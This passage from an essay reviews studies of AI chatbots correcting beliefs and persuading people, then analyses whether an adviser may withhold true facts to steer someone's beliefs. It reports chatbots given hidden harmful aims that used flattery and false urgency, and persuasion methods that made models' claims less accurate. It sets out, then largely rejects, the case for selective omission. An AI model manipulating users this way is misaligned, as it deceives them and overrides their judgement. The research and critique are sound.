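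Random examples also had an advantage in this puzzle because the true rule was broader than most people's guesses. Examples of a rule cannot disprove a guess that is broader than the rule. If someone guessed "any even numbers" and the rule was "even numbers that go up by two", every example would fit the guess. A teacher who knew the guess could expose the mistake at once by showing 6-2-4 and saying that it broke the rule.

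More people dropped out of the random group than any other, perhaps because the random numbers were frustrating. About 16 per cent of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those who saw confirming sequences. Even if everyone who dropped out is counted as having failed, about a quarter of the random group found the rule.

### Examples chosen by a teaching algorithm

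Comparing a teaching algorithm with random selection can be fairer, because both can choose from the same pool of examples. Singla and colleagues tested their greedy method on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They taught 780 workers to tell apart two invented species of insect, 300 to separate butterflies from moths, and 520 to recognise an endangered woodpecker. Each worker trained on pictures chosen by the greedy method, at random, or by an older method that assumes learners never make slips, and then sorted new pictures without help.

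Training with the greedy method reduced mistakes in all three tasks compared with no training, but its advantage over random pictures was less certain. The difference just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance for the insects (*p* = 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in 20) and narrowly missed it for the woodpeckers (*p* = 0.07). The researchers reported no such test for the butterflies. The older method did significantly worse than the greedy one on the insects and the woodpeckers. In simulations, it started with the hardest pictures, which would suit only a learner who never slipped up.

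Unfortunately, the missing test is the one for butterflies, the only task in which the teacher's assumptions about learners' beliefs came from real learners' answers. Sixty workers first labelled 160 pictures, the researchers inferred the sorting rule each seemed to use, and 15 of those rules went into the hypothesis space. For the other two tasks, the researchers drew up the possible rules themselves. The teacher had no information about individual workers in any task, so the pictures suited the mistakes that a crowd was likely to make.

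Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tried to correct one mistaken prior. People tend to assume that an image classifier will label a picture as they would. If they see a barn, they expect the label "barn", although the classifier may have chosen "flagpole". The researchers made this assumption unreliable by choosing test pictures so that the classifier mislabelled two-thirds of them.

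For each test picture, a teaching model selected four example pictures, two from each possible category. It searched for examples that would lead a simulated learner to the same answer as the classifier. The researchers also used saliency maps to highlight the parts of each picture that had most influenced the classifier's answer.

| | No explanation | Selected examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the classifier's answer correctly, all pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
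| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The explanations made people better at predicting the classifier's mistakes but somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. That comparison was between a full explanation and none. Yang and colleagues also compared the selected examples with random ones, and found that selection helped only when the classifier was right, where people's assumption already gave the right answer. When the classifier was wrong and the assumption needed correcting, the selected examples made no significant difference, and the improvement came from the maps.

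One possible reason is that the simulated learner was an image classifier, built almost identically to the one it was learning about. The participants mistakenly assumed that a machine sees what a person sees, but the simulated learner had no such bias, so the teaching model had none to correct for when it chose examples.

Methods that estimate each person's misconception have had more success, though not consistently. Ross and Andreas's method taught people better than random examples did. Chan, Markant and colleagues (*Adaptive teaching*, 2014) tried programs that estimate a learner's current hypothesis and choose examples to suit it. They reported both successes and failures, and concluded that such programs need to account for how people actually learn.

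### Removing the ingredients of a successful correction

Participants had formed most of the beliefs in those experiments only minutes earlier and cared little about them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, instead studied beliefs that people already held. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained what had persuaded them. An AI model summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. A chatbot that had been given their reasons then argued against the theory, and participants rated their confidence in the sentence again.

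The same researchers had reported in 2024 that such conversations produce unusually large reductions in belief. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in their two experiments (a standard deviation measures how much people's ratings typically vary), and the effect was still present two months later. For the new work, they recruited 2,193 American adults and removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. Participants' confidence averaged about 81 at the start.

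| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
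| **Second experiment** | |
| Nothing | 14.6 |
| Replaced the conversation with a single message | 11.8 |
| Had the AI discuss an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The share of people who went from believing the theory to doubting it also fell, from 16.5 to 5.7 per cent.

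The effect did not depend on an intention to persuade, a friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality. It did not depend on conversation either, since a single message achieved an estimated 79 per cent of the full effect. However, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so any of these factors might still make a moderate contribution.

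Costello and colleagues also checked whether people doubted the theory itself or only a detail of it. The sentence that people rated often included the evidence they had given, so someone could lower their rating because one piece of evidence was wrong and still believe in the plot. When the researchers left that evidence out, belief still fell by 13.3 points, so people had come to doubt the theory itself. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds. Across three experiments, the effect was 10.7 points for those whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

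In every version that argued against the theory, including the single message, the AI knew what the person believed and why, so none of them tested untailored evidence. The control group talked about cats and dogs, firefighters or medical care, and received no evidence about their theory. The experiments therefore show that relevant facts matter, but not how much of the benefit came from fitting the facts to the person. Costello and colleagues describe the evidence as personalised when they explain the effect, and suggest that future researchers vary the personalisation.

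A simple way to test whether targeting matters would be to send each believer a message that the AI had written for someone else. Two people may both doubt the moon landings, one because the flag seems to wave and the other because the sky has no stars. If the second person's message worked just as well on the first, the AI would only need to know which theory someone believed. If it worked much less well, it would help to know the person's reasons too. A leaflet could address both points, but it would be longer.

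### Personalised persuasion

Researchers who study persuasion have varied personalisation directly, usually to find out whether AI could manipulate voters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 707 political issues, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for one side.

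In the simplest form of personalisation, the researchers gave the model each participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They also trained some models on conversations labelled with people's attitudes, reasons and personal details, such as age and political party. In a third method, a separate model used the same information to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that participant.

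On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in opinion, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than one point. By comparison, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points, so knowing the person's views in advance had about the same effect as one or two extra claims.

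This probably underestimates the value of tailoring, because the models without personal information could still learn from what people said. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and participants who objected to an argument revealed something about their reasons. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of having personal information from the start. They also included a fixed 200-word message, which had about 70 per cent of the effect of a conversation. Everything the conversation added, including answers to people's own objections, accounted for the other 30 per cent or so.

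The experiments measured agreement with a political opinion, which is different from accuracy. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a model rewarded for changing minds may learn to make more factual claims whether or not they are true.

Other studies of personalised persuasion have had mixed results. According to the review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but other large studies found that personal information added little to a good general prompt. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. In both, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones. The bus passenger's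 teacher faced a similar risk, since a bad enough guess about the passenger's prior did more harm than neutral evidence. The cause is probably different for the donation appeals, because readers may lose interest in a message obviously meant for someone else.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored conversations with good untailored information. The trial included 1,297 parents whose child had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of several cancers, or who weren't sure whether the child had. For at least three minutes, some parents talked with a chatbot that knew their main reason for not vaccinating, while others read their government's standard health material.

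| What parents received | Immediate rise in intention to vaccinate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 |
| Chatbot in its usual style | 0.48 |
| Chatbot with short, conversational replies | 0.33 |

After 45 days, only the parents who had read the government leaflet were still more willing to vaccinate than those who had received nothing, and no group reported more vaccinations. Parents who had a chatbot were more likely to leave the study early. The trial shows that a well-written, untailored leaflet can do at least as well as a short tailored conversation. It doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the leaflet also came from an official source and covered more than a parent's main objection.

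### Later judgements and disclosed tactics

A correction may change one mistaken belief without making a person better at judging the next claim. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that had been given their answers, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

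The discussions raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items people discussed. On new items, accuracy after the discussions was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline came from people failing to recognise fake items. Participants' accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session fell by 6.8 points over the same period, which could be chance. So the study provides no evidence that people had learned to detect fake news for themselves.

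The study by Rani and colleagues is weaker evidence that the chatbot made participants worse. It had no comparison group that judged the same items without a chatbot, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the decline. Of the 105 people recruited, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. In an exploratory analysis, participants tended to be more accurate on fake items before each discussion if their chatbot asked guiding questions, and less accurate if it gave away the answer at the start. That would make sense if questions teach a method and answers settle only one case. But the researchers did not assign these strategies at random, and they looked for correlations with many strategies.

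People may also respond differently once they know what an adviser is doing. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek everyday advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward risky investments. Half used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the other half saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, the software labelled replies that contained a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or false urgency. Participants could open a label to see the wording, the tactic and the aim it might serve.

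Participants with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, toward the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those who saw the labels moved only 3.3 points. They also rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their final answers, so the labels reduced the chatbot's influence on people's beliefs without making them more doubtful in general.

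The labels were unusually reliable because they came from the chatbot's plan, where it recorded its tactic before writing each reply. A real user would not have access to this plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

The conspiracy experiments suggest that an honest adviser loses much less influence than a manipulative one by being open about its aim. When Costello and colleagues warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning. The difference could easily be chance, although the data are also compatible with the warning reducing the effect by up to 6 points. The warnings differed, since this one revealed only an intention to persuade, while the one about the manipulative adviser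 pointed out particular tricks used for a harmful aim. But someone who learns that a chatbot is flattering them has a reason to discount the flattery, whereas a fact about the moon landings is true whatever the AI is trying to achieve.

Neither warning told people that the adviser had selected true facts to offset what they already believed. That disclosure should weaken prior compensation most, because the manager could then allow for the missing records.

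## Is effect on the learner's posterior the right test for a correction?

An adviser who chooses facts by their effect on the principal's beliefs can defend the practice with a short argument:

1. The point of correcting someone is to give her true beliefs about whatever matters to her decision.
2. The adviser knows the truth better than she does.
3. He can predict how each fact will change her beliefs.
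4. Choosing among true facts wrongs nobody, as long as she ends up nearer the truth.

If all four claims hold, the adviser should give the learner the facts that move her posterior furthest toward the truth, as the posterior-effect criterion requires. An adviser with limited time has to leave something out, so it seems perverse to ignore how his selection will affect her beliefs.

### A true belief from a skewed sample

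Showing the manager only the 14 on-time records brings her estimate to 0.33, close to the true rate of 0.3. Her prior is too pessimistic and she treats the records as a random sample, but these two mistakes cancel out. If she later corrects only one of them, her estimate will be wrong again.

Suppose she realises that the late deliveries she remembers came from a different supplier. Without those memories, her prior is Beta(1, 1), and the 14 on-time records put her estimate of the late-delivery rate at 0.06. If she had seen all 20 records, it would be 0.32.

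Or suppose she finds the six late records. After seeing the 14 on-time ones, she would have put the chance of the next six all being late at about 1 in 277. Adding them brings her estimate to 0.467, the same as if she had seen the full file at the start, but she now has good reason to ask why her adviser left them out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that a belief produced by withholding true facts stays vulnerable to those facts, and that people who discover the omission will probably resent it and trust the persuader less.

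The adviser could reply that the manager's belief is no accident, since he would have chosen different records if the truth had been different. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain that process. On that view, her estimate may be justified. But the process is reliable because of the adviser, and she doesn't know she is depending on him. She will defend her estimate by pointing to 14 deliveries that don't support it.

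The selection can also distort her other beliefs, including her view of the records. Suppose she thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the records are worthless because the warehouse clerk marks every delivery "on time" without checking. Under her prior, 14 on-time deliveries in a row have a probability of about 1 in 54,000 if the records are reliable, but they are certain if the clerk never checks. By Bayes' rule, she becomes 98 per cent sure that the records are worthless, and her estimate falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. The 14 records would bring it below 0.5 only if she had initially put the chance that the records were worthless below about 1 in 98,000.

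The full file doesn't have this problem. A clerk who never checked wouldn't have marked six deliveries late, so those six records remove her suspicion, and her estimate falls to 0.467. The adviser wants to leave out these six records, even though they would make the others believable.

He could respond by applying the criterion to all her relevant beliefs at once. By that test, he should add one late record to the 14 on-time ones, which would clear the clerk and bring her estimate to 0.36. But he would be including the late record only to make a skewed sample more convincing.

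Breakey also cites David Godden's distinction between a person's epistemic situation, such as how accurate her beliefs are, and her epistemic agency, which is her ability to reason well for herself. The 14 records improve the manager's situation but not her agency. If she tends to judge suppliers from a few bad memories, she will judge the next supplier the same way.

### When the adviser is wrong

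Prior compensation is riskier when the adviser only thinks he knows the truth. The bus passenger expects a 16-minute journey, with a prior worth *k* = 2 journeys, when the true average μ\* is 10. Suppose the teacher believes the average is *t*. A teacher who can use any journeys will choose *n* of them with a total length of *k*(*t* − μ₀) + *nt*, and the passenger's new estimate will be

$$\frac{k\mu_0 + k(t - \mu_0) + nt}{k+n} = t$$

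The passenger ends up with the teacher's estimate, whatever the passenger's prior mean and the true average are, so any error in that estimate is passed on in full. Four neutral journeys averaging 10 minutes would leave the passenger two minutes off, so the teacher does better than neutral evidence only if the estimate is within two minutes of the truth. With 100 neutral journeys, it would have to be within 0.12 minutes.

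Showing more journeys doesn't reduce this error. If the teacher also misjudges the passenger's prior mean as *m*, the passenger's final error is

$$(t - \mu^*) + \frac{k(\mu_0 - m)}{k+n}$$

As *n* grows, the error from misjudging the passenger shrinks, but the error from misjudging the buses stays the same.

Zhu allows for a teacher who isn't certain of the truth. The loss is then smallest when the learner's posterior matches the teacher's own distribution of belief, so the learner takes on the teacher's doubts as well as his opinions. If the manager's adviser had no opinion before he read the file, his belief would now be Beta(7, 15), with an estimate of 0.32, and the 14 on-time records would still bring her closest to it. This protects her from false certainty if he knows how unsure he should be, but if he is confidently wrong, he will pass on both the error and the confidence.

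An adviser who is wrong but has to use real records may not be able to bring the learner all the way to his mistaken belief. Suppose the manager is right that the supplier is late 80 per cent of the time, but her adviser believes the figure is 30 per cent because he blames most of the late records on a faulty clock. If he has 20 records and only four are on time, he can lower her estimate no further than 57 per cent. If he has 100 records and 20 are on time, he can show her 17 of those, all genuine, and move her from the correct estimate to his wrong one.

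Records drawn at random can correct both people. Suppose the true rate of late records is 0.5, the manager's prior is Beta(8, 2) and her adviser's is Beta(2, 8), so their estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 are equally wrong in opposite directions. They draw 20 records at random and find that ten are late. Her estimate falls to 0.6, and his rises to 0.4. If he had instead shown her only on-time records, 30 of them would have brought her estimate down to his 0.2. He would notice his mistake only if he counted the late records he skipped. An AI adviser could spread the same mistake to all of its many users, who might take their agreement as confirmation.

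Compensation also discards whatever the principal knows. Suppose neither the adviser nor the manager knows the true rate, and her prior comes from ten real deliveries that aren't in the file, eight of them late. Her experience is then evidence, and they should combine it with the 20 records, which gives an estimate of about 0.47. She would reach the same estimate if she saw the full file without any help. An adviser needs to know that she is mistaken before he cancels out her prior, and her disagreement with him isn't enough to show that. Breakey adds that people tend to overestimate their own rationality, so those who plan to manage other people's beliefs will often be too sure that they should.

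### Predicting the effect

The adviser's predictions about the manager are no more reliable than his beliefs about the supplier. Targeting her estimate works better than giving her neutral evidence only if he knows which way she is wrong and his guess at the size of her error is less than twice the actual size. Even then, as the example of the clerk shows, if she has a doubt he hasn't thought of, it could almost cancel the effect of the records, even at 1 in 1,000. He probably wouldn't learn of it by asking her, because people rarely mention doubts that small.

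### Misleading someone with true facts

The adviser hasn't told the manager anything false. Liu and colleagues base their measure of honesty on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. By that measure, showing her the 14 on-time records is honest. They acknowledge that honesty can also include seeking balanced information over a longer period, and by that broader definition the adviser falls short.

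Breakey calls this kind of selection "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions. The persuader wants to convince someone of a claim, and sincerely believes the claim is true and well supported. He knows a fact that she might take as important evidence against it. He deliberately leaves that fact out because he worries it will mislead her, and she has no compelling reason to expect him to leave it out. The supplier example meets all five conditions.

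Breakey objects that the persuader disregards the other person's consent and autonomy. The manager agreed to hear evidence about her supplier, and she would want to hear whatever she considers relevant. Her adviser doesn't trust her to interpret the late records, so he interprets them for her without telling her, which makes her decision to keep the supplier partly his.

Other accounts of manipulation are harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one that defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The manager knows that her adviser is trying to inform her but not how he chose the records, so his influence is at least partly hidden. Another account treats manipulation as trickery that gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Her belief about the late rate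 becomes more accurate, but she also falsely believes that the records are typical, so it isn't clear whether he has tricked her.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that the trickery account fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klenk's alternative is that a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. An adviser who strictly followed the posterior-effect criterion would fit this description, because the criterion ranks facts only by their effect. The on-time records do give the manager a reason to think better of the supplier. But if she wrongly believed that firms with blue vans are always punctual, a photograph of the supplier's blue van might rank highest.

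Whether the adviser's method is acceptable if the manager benefits is a separate question. Most philosophers who think manipulation is wrong also think other considerations can outweigh the wrong. In an example from the Encyclopedia, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may have done the right thing overall, but helping her without manipulation would have been better.

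*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the harm in the process of manipulating someone from any harm that results. Its nine studies, with 10,101 participants, measured the two separately. How often an AI model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. The outcome alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an adviser's method was sound.

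The adviser can still point out that he has to leave something out. People have used the same argument to defend nudges, which steer people toward better decisions by subtly changing the presentation of a choice. The Encyclopedia answers that a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, having too little time to show every record doesn't entitle the adviser to leave out all the late ones.

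The philosopher Stephen John has defended withholding information in a real case that resembles prior compensation. He argues that the public has a false picture of how science works. When people learn that scientists sometimes exclude data sets, which he considers normal, they wrongly doubt well-supported findings such as global warming. Scientists may therefore have an ethical reason to keep such practices from the public.

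Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as tools. John himself accepts that concealment can strengthen the false picture of science that caused the problem. The public misunderstands what the exclusions mean, so scientists could instead explain why they excluded the data. This would take longer, and some people wouldn't accept the explanation, but those who did would also understand the next case.

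Breakey accepts some selection of facts. Teachers may leave things out for young children, whose autonomy is less developed, and a salesperson or politician may argue one side because listeners expect it. Withholding facts from an unsuspecting adult might be justified in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes.

### The publicity test

Breakey says rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", because it cannot work if the other person understands it and consents to it. An adviser can apply this test to any rule for choosing facts by asking whether the principal would accept the rule if she knew it, and whether the selection would still work.

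Leaving out the late records stops working once the manager knows about it, because she can work out that the missing six were late. She might tell her adviser in advance to show her whatever gets her closest to the truth. But if she trusted him that much, she would probably also believe him if he told her the late rate was about 30 per cent, so he wouldn't need to select any records. Zhu excludes this option by assuming that the teacher may use only examples. The assumption makes sense for training many computer systems, but a human adviser can usually just say what he thinks.

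Some rules for leaving out facts pass the test. Courts often bar lawyers from telling jurors about a defendant's similar past misconduct, because jurors might give it too much weight. Breakey points out that jurors know about such restrictions. The rule still works because knowing that it exists doesn't tell them whether this defendant has a record. Jurors who want a just verdict can also accept it. Similarly, if the manager knows that dramatic stories distort her judgement, she could ask her adviser to give her only figures.

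A method of influence can work openly and still be unacceptable. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor influences a judge who knows exactly how he designed his investigation. But if the judge wanted to convict only guilty people, she would prefer an investigation that always revealed the truth.

A principal might also reject a good rule because of the mistaken belief it would correct. If the manager is sure that the supplier is hopeless, she may think that looking at any records is a waste of time. A fairer test is whether she would accept the rule for choosing evidence about suppliers in general, before she knew which way it would shift her belief in this case.

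### Other ways to choose facts

The table applies several rules to the manager with a Beta(8, 2) prior and no doubts about the clerk. The last row covers the case where her adviser can show her that the late deliveries she remembers came from another supplier.

| Rule | What she learns | Her estimate if she is naive | Her estimate if she knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest effect on her posterior | 14 on-time records | 0.33 | 0.467 |
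| Full disclosure | All 20 records | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Representative sample | 3 late and 7 on-time records, drawn at random | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Relevance by the adviser's beliefs | The facts he finds most telling | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts |
| Explain her mistake, then disclose everything | The source of her memories, and all 20 records | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Full disclosure takes time, and irrelevant details can do harm. People tend to return to 50–50 after an irrelevant clue, and in simulations by Albertazzi and colleagues this habit made beliefs less accurate and delayed decisions. An adviser who adds the drivers' names and the colour of the vans to the delivery records may therefore weaken the records' effect.

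A summary saves much of this time. "Six of the 20 deliveries were late" gives the manager everything she needs from the file to update her estimate, and she can ask to see the records if she doubts the count. When an adviser can summarise the evidence this easily, lack of time is a poor reason for leaving half of it out.

A random sample is useful when the adviser can't summarise the evidence, or when the principal doesn't trust him to. He doesn't need to know her prior, and both of them can learn from the result. But a small sample may not change a firmly held belief.

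An adviser who chooses facts by his own view of their relevance can use what he knows about the subject. He might tell the manager that the supplier hired more drivers in March, and that five of the six late deliveries came before then. Breakey allows this kind of emphasis even if there isn't time to cover the other side, but lack of time stops being an excuse in a long or repeated conversation. But the adviser may overlook what worries the principal, and if he is wrong about the subject, he will probably also be wrong about which facts are relevant.

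The adviser can use the manager's prior to decide where to start and what to explain, without withholding anything she would want to know. He might ask whether all the late deliveries she remembers came from this supplier. If she finds that some came from other suppliers, the full file will bring her estimate to 0.32, slightly closer to the truth than the 14 selected records would. He can also save time by leaving out what she already knows. Breakey doesn't count this kind of omission as manipulation, because the other person can bring up the missing information herself.

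The order of the records makes no difference to someone who follows Bayes' rule and reads them all, since the product of the likelihoods is the same in any order. But it matters if she stops early. An adviser who puts the 14 on-time records first, expecting her to read no further, has in effect left out the other six. He can avoid this by giving her the totals first.

These open methods sometimes leave the principal worse off. Suppose the manager holds her belief twice as firmly, at Beta(16, 4), and her adviser can't find its source. Seeing all 20 records would lower her estimate only to 0.55, so she would drop the supplier and lose £2,000, at the earlier rate of £10,000 per unit of utility. Seeing only the 14 on-time records would lower it to 0.47, and she would keep the supplier. Someone who cared only about the outcome would therefore tell the adviser to hide the other six.

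But he could also tell her his own estimate and his reasons, or ask her to wait while he finds more evidence. A little over 30 representative records in all would bring her below 0.5, so being honest would take about a dozen more records. If there were no time to get them and she still disagreed with him, he would have to choose between letting her make an expensive mistake and deceiving her about the evidence. By Breakey's standard, a loss of £2,000 wouldn't justify the deception.

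### What the principal would want if she knew the facts

An adviser may sometimes need to estimate what the principal would want if she knew the facts, without trying to change her mind. Suppose the supplier's contract is up for renewal while the manager is on holiday and out of reach, and she has left the decision to him. He can suppose that she believes the late rate is θ\*, and work out which action she would choose:

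$$a_{\text{informed}} = \arg\max_a U(a, \theta^*)$$

If he is unsure of the rate, he can average over his own probabilities *Q* and choose the action with the highest 𝔼_*Q*[*U*(*a*, θ)]. Both formulas use her utilities but leave out her prior, because he is supposing that she already has the facts. At a late rate of 0.3, keeping the supplier is worth 0.2 to her and dropping it is worth 0, so he should renew. He would reach the same answer if she had started with an estimate of 0.1.

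A teacher who tried to find the answer by imagining how the learner would respond to evidence could get it wrong. For example, she would still drop the supplier after seeing ten representative records, but that would show only that ten records weren't enough to inform her.

The adviser can still be wrong about the late rate, in which case he will be wrong about what an informed manager would choose. He could also misunderstand her values, for instance if she wants to drop the supplier because its staff are rude. When she returns, he should tell her what he assumed so that she can correct him.

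Some philosophers have used the same idea to define what is good for a person. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is rational if it survives when the person repeatedly confronts it with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. In 1986 Peter Railton suggested that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

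How vividly someone presents a fact makes no difference to a Bayesian with fixed values, but it can change what a real person chooses. Someone who knows the risks of an operation might refuse it after watching a film of one. The Encyclopedia mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. If a patient's choice depends on the wording, there may be no single answer to what she would want if informed. Egonsson's *Preference and Information* examines how philosophers should formulate the requirement that preferences be informed.

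Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. The writer Gwern reconstructs his reasoning in *Against utilitarianism*. To judge which of several possible lives would be best for her, a person may need to know what it is like to live each one. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. Someone who has been rich, for example, can't experience a simple life as someone who has known nothing else would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can judge each one afresh, but her judgements at different times may conflict. Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, that people need different traits to appreciate different lives and nobody can have all those traits at once.

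Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires the informed self never to make a mistake, a standard almost no moral theory could meet. The post also describes Stephen Campbell's view that people can compare lives roughly, as they compare flavours of ice cream, and Mark Murphy's suggestion that a theory requiring less information might escape Sobel's criticism. Another reader suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would choose one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for her.

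In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that the values of an idealised self can serve as an authoritative standard, partly because what that self would value may be indeterminate.

These problems are much less serious for an adviser correcting a single factual mistake. He needs to suppose only that the manager knows the late rate, and he can check whether her choice would change if she learned it in a different order or wording. If a patient's choice did change, he could tell her so, give her both wordings and leave the decision to her.

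David Enoch raised a different objection in 2005. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, if a person's good is whatever her informed self would want, it is unclear why being informed should matter. This is a problem for a theory of what makes things valuable, but not for the manager's adviser, because the late rate doesn't depend on what the manager believes. What she would choose if she knew the rate is therefore a better guide for him than what she would choose now.
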